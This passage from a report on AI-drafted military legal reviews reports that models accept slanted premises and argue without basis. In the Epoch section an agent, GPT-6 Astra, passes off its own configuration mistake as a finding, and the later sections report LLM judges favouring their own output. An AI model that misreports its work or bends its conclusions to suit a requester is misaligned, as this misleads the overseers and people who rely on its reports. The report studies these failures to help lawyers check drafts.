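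Retrieval helps less when a source is real but does not support the point. Moss told Brandt that Reyes "had the morning off to sleep". Even if Moss was right, this shows only that Reyes had a chance to sleep, not that Reyes slept. The statement mentions Reyes, the morning and sleep, so a search for evidence of rest would rank it first. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes the same problem in case law, where a passage can share a claim's legal vocabulary and factual setting without supporting it. To test models on this, the researchers kept the case the same but changed the page cited, which nobody could detect without reading the page.

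Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933, or 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The true share is probably higher, because the tracker can include only errors that somebody noticed, and a misused authority is easier to miss than an invented case. In court, an opposing lawyer has a reason to look for such errors, but nobody on the other side reads Novak's review before she sends it to the commander.

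Demir also tested what models do when the right authority is unavailable. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage in which a court cites a case, with the court's description of that case removed. The models had to choose the missing description from several options or answer "none of these." In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer. Six language models picked a wrong description in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Most of the six were small, cheap models, and Demir set them to reason as little as possible, so the best current models would probably do better. Jev, the most cautious system tested, gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong description in 30 percent of the 1,670 questions, but it also answered "none of these" to 26 percent of the questions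 that did have a correct description.

The same situation arises when a document is missing from the retrieval collection. If nobody has loaded the regulation on reprimands, for example, the search will still return the closest matches, and the model may well base its answer on them.

A rule can also be real, accurately quoted and on point, and still not apply. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority supports a legal claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, the date and the forum, among other things. By that standard, relying on an accurate quotation from the 2016 edition of Army Regulation 15-6 is an error if the 2025 edition changed the rule. A model may use the older edition because more of its training text relies on it, and it may confuse one service's rules with another's because Army, Navy and Air Force lawyers write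 about investigations in similar language. Having the model draw on a collection of only current Army regulations prevents most of these errors. Having it draw on a shared drive full of old memoranda makes them more likely, as with the Air Force's rescinded opinions.

### Missing facts, slanted conclusions and false certainty

The maintenance entry about the brakes is easy to leave out because Brandt made no finding on the truck's condition. If Novak asks for a review of the findings, her request won't mention the entry. A search for passages about speed, rest or negligence might not return the words "pulls left under braking". Here a system that retrieves passages can do worse than one that processes all 84 pages at once, which current models can do.

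Other facts are missing because the model never had them, such as the repair planned for Monday and the two documents that Novak withheld. Any draft will read as if they didn't exist, so she has to add whatever follows from them herself. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats omissions and unsupported claims as separate problems to show the human reviewer. That makes sense, because a reviewer can start from the draft to check its claims but has to start from the file to find what was left out.

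A slanted conclusion often begins with the request. Suppose the battalion's executive officer had asked for "a legal review supporting the reprimand of Specialist Reyes", and Novak had pasted those words into the prompt. Developers train models to follow instructions, and this instruction specifies the conclusion. The draft might then describe the brake problem as "noted but not causal", which sounds like analysis even though nobody has inspected the truck.

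Research on civilian users supports this. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which concerns people who represent themselves in court, describes the most worrying outcome as a model accepting a user's mistaken legal premise and building on it. The paper judges this outcome probably the most likely as well, but does not measure it. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested systems that use retrieval, known technically as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Using 142 questions written by hand, they found high error rates when the question contained a false assumption. Demir cites another study in which researchers told models to stop if the facts gave no basis for an argument, and most of the models argued anyway.

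Retrieval does not help with this slant, because a search for evidence of negligence will find evidence of negligence. It may even make the slant harder to see, since every sentence in the draft will have a genuine exhibit to support it.

AI drafts convey false certainty partly because models pick up the confident stock phrases of legal reviews. "The evidence clearly establishes" reads the same whether the evidence is a video or one sergeant's recollection. The finished text also omits the model's internal probabilities, which would be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence anyway because they measure how likely the words are. The file does not show whether Reyes slept between 0815 and the accident that night, and an accurate draft would say so. A draft that reads "Specialist Reyes was adequately rested (Statement of Sergeant Moss)" correctly cites the document Brandt relied on, but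 the citation makes a weak finding look settled.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, contains factual questions in law, health, software and other fields. The firm uses it to measure a model's "hallucination rate", which is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The lowest listed rate is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, but its hallucination rate works out to more than 50 percent.

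Each figure is the firm's count of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. The other questions in that group received partly right answers or none.

In published scores, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answers 79 of every 100 questions correctly. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12 wrong and decline or only partly answer about 9. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly, or about 57 percent, although the model gets only about 12 percent of all questions wrong.

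A low rate can be just as misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list at 8 percent, but it can presumably answer far fewer legal questions correctly than Fable 5.2. An office needs to know both how often a model can answer correctly and what it does when it can't. Scores also vary with a model's settings. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.2 a net score of 67 at its highest setting and 64 at high effort.

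*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains that the models answer these questions from memory, without documents or search tools. The rates are therefore relevant if Novak asks a chatbot which paragraph of Army Regulation 15-6 now contains the reviewer's questions, but they are of little use for predicting what happens if she uploads the regulation first.

### Tests of legal research and drafting tools

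The best-known test of tools that use retrieval, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), found that AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. The test is now out of date because it covered the products as they were in 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution for that reason. The problem has not disappeared, though. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for legal propositions without checking them.

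LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a later study that compared three legal research products and a general model, ChatGPT, with a group of lawyers. According to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025), the AI tools averaged 80 percent for accuracy and the lawyers 71 percent. For the authority behind the answers, the legal products scored 76 percent, ChatGPT 70 percent and the lawyers 68 percent. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question. An office could reasonably start research with these tools, but an average accuracy of 80 percent is too low to send out the answers unread.

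In a 2026 study, Das and colleagues tested four models with two search methods on questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The best of the four models was GPT-5, from 2025, so a current system should do better. But GPT-5's results also depended heavily on the search method. On data protection, 20 percent of its answers contained a faulty claim when the system searched by keyword, compared with 36 percent when it searched by meaning.

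The study also shows how small error rates add up. With keyword search, only 1.5 percent of GPT-5's claims about data protection were faulty, but the average answer made about 18 claims, so one answer in five contained a fault. A review of Brandt's report might easily make 60 claims. If the error rate were the same and the errors were independent, about 60 percent of such reviews would contain at least one faulty claim.

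The current test closest to Novak's task is Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, in which a model receives a set of documents and must produce a finished piece of legal work, such as a report on the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. The benchmark has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Three other models grade each piece against a list of criteria and check it against the documents for hallucinations.

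| Model, at its highest setting | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks with every criterion met and no material hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

A material hallucination is one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The best model produced one in about every 33 tasks but fell short on roughly four tasks in five, so nearly all of its failures must have come from missed criteria rather than invention. Many of these were probably minor, but a missed criterion could also be the equivalent of the brake fault. A lawyer who has learned to look mainly for fake citations would be checking for an error that this model rarely makes.

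Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than Astra for Law but averaged more than one material hallucination per task, so an office that chose a tool only for its thoroughness could get a less reliable one. Vals AI publishes its own run of the same benchmark and warns that its results are not comparable with these, so anyone comparing products also needs to know who ran each test.

### What ARMOR 2025 tested

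None of these tests covers the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), presented at a military communications conference in May, tested models on rules that operational lawyers use. The Virginia Tech team drew on the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, a Marine Corps training document on the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which governs the conduct of Defense Department personnel. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned individual rules into three-option multiple-choice questions. People then checked that the source supported the correct answer and that the other options were wrong. The result was 519 questions in 12 categories, including proportionality, detainees and accurate reporting.

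In one question, a unit has found a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The first option is that any civilian casualties make the attack unlawful. The second, which is correct, allows the attack only if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. The third allows it without restriction.

The paper counts 21 models but lists scores for only 20. The accuracy figures are averages across the 12 categories.

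| Accuracy | Models | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 95.0–95.4% | Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini | None |
| 94.1–94.8% | o4-mini, DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 4 17B, Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 17B: 2 |
| 90.9–93.9% | o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen 2.5 7B Turbo | DeepSeek R1: 7; Claude 4.5 Haiku: 6; Claude 3.5 Haiku: 3 |
| 81.1–89.6% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 14B, Qwen 3 Next 80B, Mistral 7B | Qwen 3 Next 80B: 9; Llama 3 8B: 6 |

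The models refused to answer at most 1.7 percent of the questions. Johns and colleagues suggest that words such as "engage" trigger some models' filters against violent content. They also counted any response other than A, B or C as a refusal, so a few refusals may have been formatting mistakes. The models did better at recognizing facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing considerations, as proportionality requires. Even the stronger models scored lower on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning.

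A score of 95 percent shows that a model can usually recognize a correct statement of a basic rule listed beside two incorrect ones. That is useful because a model that confused proportionality with a ban on all civilian harm would be a poor choice for drafting. But in the question about the 15 civilians, someone has already selected the relevant facts and identified the legal issue, and both wrong options are extreme enough to rule out without much knowledge of the law.

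To draft a legal review, a model has to find the issue itself. If a multiple-choice question had asked which of the commander's four questions Brandt failed to answer, and had listed the condition of the truck as an option, most of these models would probably have chosen it. That doesn't show that they would raise the point unprompted after reading 84 pages. A multiple-choice answer also doesn't show whether a model would invent citations or misquote witnesses in a draft, or how sure it is of its answer.

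ARMOR 2025 can reward answers based on superseded rules, because Johns and colleagues used an edition of the Joint Ethics Regulation that includes amendments only through 2011. If the department has changed a rule since then, a model that gave the current answer would lose the point.

Johns and colleagues conclude that it is premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls. They may well be right, but these scores are not enough to establish it. They also write that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action. That would be more relevant to drafting than any of the scores, but they give no count. The team chose mostly small open models because forces in the field may need to run a model on limited hardware. None of the models tested is among today's best, so the scores provide little evidence of what a current model on GenAI.mil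 would get right.

### Testing before release

A legal office may not be able to count on the Pentagon to have run a better test before a tool reaches its lawyers. The tasks of the department's Responsible AI Division include "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 from GAO, Congress's audit agency. But by February 2026 the division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete.

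Even with these vacancies, the Army could test its own tools thoroughly, because the department leaves much of this work to the services and agencies. But GAO's survey of ten AI projects gives some reason for doubt. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks. The answers date from summer 2025, and GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

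Offices may also have trouble learning from each other. In a separate report, GAO found that the department's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract. A staff judge advocate who wants to know how another command tested its drafting tool may have to find someone there to ask.

For now, a staff judge advocate should not assume that an approved tool has passed a test of legal drafting, because approval for CUI means only that the system may hold the information. A test on old files, like the one suggested for measuring the benefits of drafting tools, would be a start, but the testers should add a case designed to trigger each kind of error. They could ask about a rule that is missing from the collection and see whether the tool reports the gap. They could load the 2016 and 2025 editions of Army Regulation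 15-6 together and see which one the draft applies. They could also submit Brandt's report twice, once with a neutral request and once with a request to support the reprimand, and compare the conclusions.

A fully staffed central office could write such a test once and share it with every legal office. Without a central office like that, each legal office has to write its own test and rerun it whenever the vendor replaces the model.

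## How a lawyer can check a draft well enough to find its errors

Even a good test of a drafting tool measures only how often the tool makes errors, so the lawyer still has to find the errors in each draft. Suppose Captain Novak had skipped her notes and tables and asked the tool for the whole memorandum on the truck accident in one request. She would have a tidy four-page draft concluding that Lieutenant Brandt's investigation was legally sufficient, and no idea which sentences were wrong.

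### Reading, verifying and redoing the analysis

A lawyer who says "I checked it" might mean several things. Novak could read the draft by itself and ask whether it makes sense. She could verify it by comparing each statement with its source. Or she could redo the analysis by working out her own answer from the file and the regulation, then comparing it with the draft.

| What Novak does | Errors she can find | Errors she will probably miss |
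|---|---|---|
| Reads the draft | Contradictions, a wrong name, a conclusion that does not follow from the stated facts | Invented sources, misquotations, superseded rules, missing facts |
| Verifies the draft | Invented sources, misquotations, real sources that do not support the point, superseded rules | Missing facts, a slanted conclusion |
| Redoes the analysis | Missing facts, a slanted conclusion, unwarranted certainty | Small errors of detail, such as one wrong figure in a quotation |

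Reading a draft is the weakest check because an invented source looks just like a real one. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describes an insolvency decision that rested on six authorities, three of which did not exist. The tribunal had found them through its own research. Its decision survived a first appeal, but India's Supreme Court intervened in July 2026. The judges in the first appeal presumably read the decision, but it seems none of them looked up the cases.

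Verifying the draft would have exposed those three authorities within minutes. It would not lead Novak to the mechanic's note that the truck pulled to the left under braking, because the draft never mentions the note. Redoing the analysis would lead her there, but she might then skim the parts of the draft she agrees with and miss that it quotes Private Dunn as saying "about 35" when Dunn said "about 30". A sound review therefore needs both, although redoing the analysis can be brief in a simple case.

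The Army's doctrine writers, who produce its manuals on how to fight, have a stricter rule than many offices. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) quotes their director, Richard Creed: "Humans will review every line of what an LLM produces for accuracy." That is a good minimum for a legal office, but a reviewer who checks every line can still fail to notice an omission.

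The rule also depends on who is reviewing. Stenson describes a test question that a model based on an outdated manual, an error the user caught only because of their expertise. Doctrine authors usually know their subject well and work on projects that take years, but a captain may be reviewing a vehicle accident for the first time, with the file due on Friday. That captain can't count on recognizing an outdated rule, so they have to open the regulation.

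### The order of the review

It makes sense to begin with the checks that can eliminate a whole paragraph, such as whether the regulation it relies on still applies. If it doesn't, the lawyer has no reason to compare the draft's quotation with it.

1. Open every cited source, including the familiar ones. A reputable legal product is no reason to skip this. LLRX reports that in *U.S. v. Farris*, in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. If Novak can't find a source, she removes it and whatever depends on it.
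2. Confirm that the source is current and applies to the Army. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian law and found that they did well on settled contract principles and older cases. On recent changes, such as the 2018 amendments to a statute on contract remedies, their rate of confident errors reached 31.7 percent. Novak should therefore be most suspicious where a rule has changed recently, as Army Regulation 15-6 did in 2025, however sure the draft sounds.
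3. Compare each quotation with the original. Searching Dunn's statement for "about 35" takes seconds and finds nothing. Novak should also read the sentences on either side, because a quotation can be accurate and still omit the witness's next words, such as "but I was half asleep".
4. Trace each factual claim to an exhibit and a page, and ask whether the exhibit proves it. Sergeant Moss's statement about Specialist Reyes's free morning would fail that test.
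5. Search for what is missing. Novak puts the draft aside and goes through the list of exhibits, marking each one the draft doesn't cite. She then compares the commander's four questions with the answers. Either check would bring her to the condition of the truck.
6. Argue the opposite conclusion. Novak writes a paragraph explaining why the report should go back to Brandt. If it is easy to write and cites real exhibits, the words "clearly establishes" cannot stay in the draft, and perhaps the conclusion can't either.
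7. Decide whether to adopt the draft, correct it or throw it away. Several serious errors are a reason to throw it away, because a draft with many errors that Novak caught probably has others that she didn't.

Software can help with the fourth step while the lawyer still reads the file itself. *Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, found in an experiment with 206 law students that AI highlighting inside a legal complaint cut the time they took by 30 percent. A highlighted exhibit keeps the surrounding text in view, whereas a summary removes it.

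The drawback of this order is that Novak spends the first four steps looking at what the draft discusses, and is tired by the time she reaches the fifth and sixth, where she is most likely to find a serious error. It would help if she wrote a short provisional answer to each of the reviewer's questions before opening the draft and, if the deadline allows, left the fifth and sixth steps until the next morning.

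### The arithmetic of errors and minutes

Suppose a draft makes 20 checkable claims, each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent, so about 33 percent of such drafts contain at least one error. A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the chance that a given claim is still wrong to 1 percent, while one who catches 90 percent reduces it to 0.2 percent.

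| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Drafts that still contain an error |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Half | 18% |
| 90 percent | 4% |

If a lawyer catches half the errors, nearly one draft in five would still go to the commander with an error in it. The lawyer would probably think the review had gone well, because it found a mistake in many of the drafts.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. A model that relies on the 2016 edition of a regulation may get five claims wrong at once. If errors cluster like this, the same average error rate means that fewer drafts contain errors, but those drafts contain more of them. Clustering also makes errors easier to find, since one outdated paragraph number should prompt the lawyer to check the rest. The calculation doesn't account for missing facts, because it covers only the 20 claims in the draft.

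Checking also reduces the time saved by AI drafting. Suppose a review takes 240 minutes without AI, and an assisted draft takes 60 minutes before any checking. That leaves 180 minutes to check 20 claims, so the lawyer saves time only if checking averages less than 9 minutes per claim. At 5 minutes per claim, the whole review takes 160 minutes, a third less than without AI. If the lawyer spends another hour searching for missing facts and arguing the other side, the break-even point falls to 6 minutes per claim.

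Finding a paragraph in a current regulation might take two minutes, but working out whether Reyes was rested could easily take twenty. Whether the tool saves time therefore depends on the file, and an office that measures only drafting speed will overestimate the time saved.

Shortening the draft is the easiest way to improve these figures. A review with 60 claims would leave only 3 minutes for each, and about 70 percent of such drafts would contain an error before checking. A review with 12 claims would leave 15 minutes for each, and about 22 percent would contain an error. Models tend to write at length unless asked not to, so Novak could reasonably ask for only the facts on which a finding depends. One of the doctrine writers told Stenson that they had kept a single sentence from three paragraphs a tool produced, and one sentence is quick to check.

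An unaided review is not free of errors either, since a tired captain can misquote Dunn without any help from software.

### Why careful lawyers still miss errors

The arithmetic uses a fixed number for the share of errors caught, but that share depends on how the draft reaches the lawyer. Automation bias lowers it, and so does anchoring, the tendency to keep later judgments close to the first answer one sees. Even without a machine, a senior lawyer who reads a captain's "legally sufficient" before opening the file can be anchored just as Novak can.

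Legal training does not seem to remove the problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists controlled experiments that found anchoring in jurors and professional magistrates. It also lists experiments that found confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. The participants responded to written scenarios rather than AI drafts, but a lawyer who starts from a draft's conclusion faces much the same risk of bias.

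Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from studies of people who are not lawyers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably.

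An office can act on the finding about effort. More lawyers will check a citation if it opens the exhibit at the right page. Lawyers will let more wrong paragraphs through if accepting one takes a single click but rejecting one requires a written reason. Managers may like having those reasons on record, but requiring them would lead to less checking.

General warnings probably help less. In a Boston University study described in Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex mathematics before the students used it for both. The warning made them significantly more likely to verify the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline.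 An annual training slide that reads "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to do better with a captain who has found the tool reliable for months.

Encountering an actual error might work better. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who check more find more fabrications, and the students were describing their own habits. Still, a supervisor could test the idea with little effort by planting known errors in practice drafts and showing each captain which ones they missed. Planted errors would become more useful as models improve, because a lawyer who checks fifty sound drafts in a row will find it hard to stay alert.

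### The Minnesota trial

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* comes closest to testing how AI affects a lawyer's own reasoning. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, published it in April 2026. It reports a randomized trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Each student did four tasks in order, all on the same unfamiliar subject, legal restrictions that stay attached to personal property. The AI tool was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

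Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* gives the study's design and time limits. Its author, a consultant, had commented on a draft of the study. The results in the table come from that piece, Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas.

| Stage | Task | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, up to 75 minutes | Summarize a legal rule from five sources | Half the students | Memos 50–70% better with AI, and finished sooner |
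| Comprehension, 10 minutes | Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | Nobody | No real difference: 3.86 correct answers against 3.88 |
| Application, up to 60 minutes | Apply the rule to new facts | Nobody | Students who had used AI for the synthesis did better |
| Revision, 20 minutes | Improve the application memo | Everybody | Weaker memos often improved; stronger ones sometimes got worse |

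At the first stage, the average student without AI was at the 25th percentile for quality, and the average student with it was at the 71st. A commenter on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, puts the average times at 70 minutes without AI and 61 with it. That saving of about 13 percent is far smaller than a fall from 240 minutes to 60, although the 75-minute limit may have hidden some of the difference.

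The same commenter suspected that the unaided students had too little time to absorb the material. One of the researchers replied that the packet was only 12 pages long, that they had tested the time limit beforehand, and that students who used an average of 70 of their 75 minutes had evidently had enough time. That last point isn't very convincing, because an average so close to the limit suggests that many students ran out of time.

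Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that the researchers instructed the students with AI to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, read the sources themselves, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions. The first result therefore supports using AI together with verification on a packet short enough to read in full, but not reading only the draft when the file is 84 pages long.

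#### The benefit that remained without AI

In the third stage, students who had used AI for the synthesis worked without it and did better than those who had not used it. Before the trial, the researchers had registered the opposite prediction, because they expected students who used AI to learn less. The advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of each student's first memo, and Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rule.

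Better notes could explain the results at least as well. The students could consult their own first memo during the application task, and those who had used AI had better memos to work from. They took only the comprehension test without their notes, and the two groups scored the same on it. Six questions may be too few to reveal a difference in understanding, so the trial doesn't show which explanation is right.

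The difference would matter if the commander stopped Novak in a corridor, away from her notes, and asked why he couldn't reprimand Reyes that afternoon. In either case, the trial gives no reason to fear that a lawyer who uses AI to organize the material at the start will know less, at least over a few hours. The researchers did not test the effect of using AI this way for years.

#### The harm in revision

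At the last stage, the lowest-scoring students gained nearly two points and the highest-scoring lost up to eight, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. Schwarcz suspects that students were tired at the end of a three-hour session and deferred too much to the tool, which blurred their carefully chosen wording, though he told the American Arbitration Association that this was speculation.

The caution is justified because every student used AI at this stage, so nobody knows what the same tired students would have done to their good memos without it. Some of the pattern might also come from the grading. If grades are a little unreliable, some of the best memos will have been graded too high the first time and will score lower the second time, even if the revisions did not make them worse.

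Older models produced a similar pattern. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4's effect on law exams depended heavily on how strong the student already was. The newer tools in the productivity trial by Schwarcz and colleagues helped strong students too, so a better model may reduce the harm. But Schwarcz thinks hurried polishing may be a special case, because people reading their own text see the meaning they intended even when the wording no longer matches it.

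This could happen to Novak's own conclusion that the evidence "does not yet support" the finding of negligence. If a polishing pass drops "yet", her request for a brake inspection begins to look like a rejection of the finding, and the commander might close the matter without anyone inspecting the brakes. The new sentence would still be grammatical, so nothing in it would alert her to the change. If she wants help with style, she should have the software mark every change, review each one before accepting it, and keep the tool away from the sentences that state her conclusion.

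In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz advises limiting AI to narrow, well-defined parts of a project and using it less under tight deadlines or when tired. The second recommendation is hard to follow in a legal office with two hundred files waiting, because its lawyers will want the tool most when they are rushed or tired. The office could at least leave the riskier steps for a better time of day. For example, a captain can have the tool build a chronology at six in the evening, check it the next morning, and only then write the conclusion.

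### Whether a second model can do the checking

A second model could save the lawyer time by comparing 60 claims with an 84-page file in a few minutes, and it would check the last claim as thoroughly as the first. But models can be bad at evaluating their own work.

The research group Epoch AI has tested leading models on tasks from its daily work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It did not notice its mistake and reported the failures as a key finding about those models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A tool that misread the truck file could likewise treat its misreading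 as a finding when Novak asked it to check the draft.

A model may also favor its own work over someone else's. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), reporting on what appears to be the same study, adds that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could worsen it, so an office can't assume that the newest model will judge most fairly.

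A model that checks its own draft is likely to favor it, even if the author's name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every one ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Knowing who had written each answer made little difference. The models also favored answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount, so having one Gemini model check another would not give Novak an independent opinion.

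Some of this apparent favoritism may be a failure to recognize errors. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a model often approves its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, and would approve the same answer from any source. After the researchers corrected for this, self-preference almost disappeared on a set of mathematics problems, but some remained on a test of general knowledge.

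Gaps in a model's information harm Novak as much as favoritism does. A model that had no information about the 2025 edition of Army Regulation 15-6 when it wrote the draft will still have none when it checks the draft. She can reduce the problem by giving the checker the current regulation and by choosing a model from a different developer, which GenAI.mil makes fairly easy. But the two models were probably trained on much of the same text about the 2016 edition, so they may still miss some of the same errors. The checker would also lack the safety statement and the hospital letter that Novak withheld.

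A second model is useful to the extent that it catches errors the lawyer misses. In the example with 20 claims, a lawyer who catches half the errors leaves at least one error in 18 percent of drafts. If a second model catches half of what the lawyer missed, the figure falls to about 10 percent. If it misses the same errors as the lawyer, the figure stays at 18 percent, and the lawyer has a false sense of security.

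The question Novak asks the model also matters. "Is this review sound?" calls for an overall judgment of quality, which may be what models do worst. In a test by Anthropic, most frontier models did no better than chance at predicting which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Models may judge legal reviews better because they are more structured than research proposals, but an office should want evidence of this before relying on a model's judgment.

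Narrow requests are safer because Novak can check the answers quickly. She could ask for a table that sets each quotation in the draft beside the exact words of the exhibit, a list of every exhibit the draft doesn't cite, and the best argument for returning the report to Brandt. The list of uncited exhibits should include the mechanic's note, and she would lose only about a minute on anything irrelevant the model lists.

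The lawyer can run the comparison of quotations before she starts her review, since it shows her the original words. She should see the list of uncited exhibits only after she has searched the file herself, because otherwise she will probably check only the exhibits it lists.

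## What the lawyer's signature commits the lawyer to

When Captain Novak finishes checking the review of the truck accident, she signs it. By signing, she adopts the text as her own advice and becomes responsible for all of it, including the sentences a machine wrote. The U.S. Army's *Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* (2025), also known as Army Regulation 27-26, define a signature to include any electronic symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the writing". A click therefore counts if Novak means it as her signature, but a signature block that software adds to every memorandum doesn't count until she adopts it as hers.

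No single rule lists what a military lawyer promises by signing a legal review, so the commitment has to come from the general conduct rules. The commitment is clearer for papers filed in the military's criminal appeals courts. Under a joint rule printed in the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026), a signature certifies that the statements in the paper are true and correct to the best of the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief".

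### Competence and candor

The U.S. Army certified its conduct rules as current in March 2025, but the text dates from 2018, before ChatGPT was released. Rule 1.1 requires the "knowledge, skill, thoroughness, and preparation" that the work reasonably needs. According to the comments on the rule, competent work includes inquiry into the facts as well as the law, and the attention required depends partly on what is at stake. Novak could not satisfy this by reading only the draft, because the facts are in the file. Under the comments, the most fundamental legal skill may be identifying the kind of legal problem a situation involves. In this file, that meant noticing that Lieutenant Brandt had never answered the commander's question about the truck.

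Another comment says lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The comments guide lawyers without adding obligations, so Novak would not break the rule merely by misunderstanding how retrieval works, though she might if that misunderstanding led her to trust a source that did not exist.

Rule 2.1 requires independent professional judgment and candid advice, and its comment entitles the client to "the lawyer's honest assessment". This rule comes closest to explaining what makes advice the lawyer's own. Even if every sentence in the memorandum is correct, it cannot express Novak's assessment unless she has decided for herself whether the evidence shows negligence. Once she has, she can keep whole pages of the model's wording. Her client is formally the Department of the Army, not the battalion commander, so she owes the same candor when the commander hopes for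 a different answer.

Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal, and requires the lawyer to correct any material false statement he or she made earlier. The Army's definition of a tribunal includes separation boards and disability evaluations as well as courts. Novak's memorandum goes to a commander, so this rule probably does not cover it. The rule would apply if she later used the same text to argue before a board deciding whether to discharge Specialist Reyes.

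Sometimes a lawyer can honestly sign only part of a review. In a comment on evaluations lawyers prepare for outsiders, the Army says the report should describe any material limits on the lawyer's inquiry. That would be good practice for internal reviews too. If Novak had time to check only the evidence about speed, she could write, "I have not reviewed the maintenance records," and limit her opinion accordingly, so that the commander would know what her signature does not cover.

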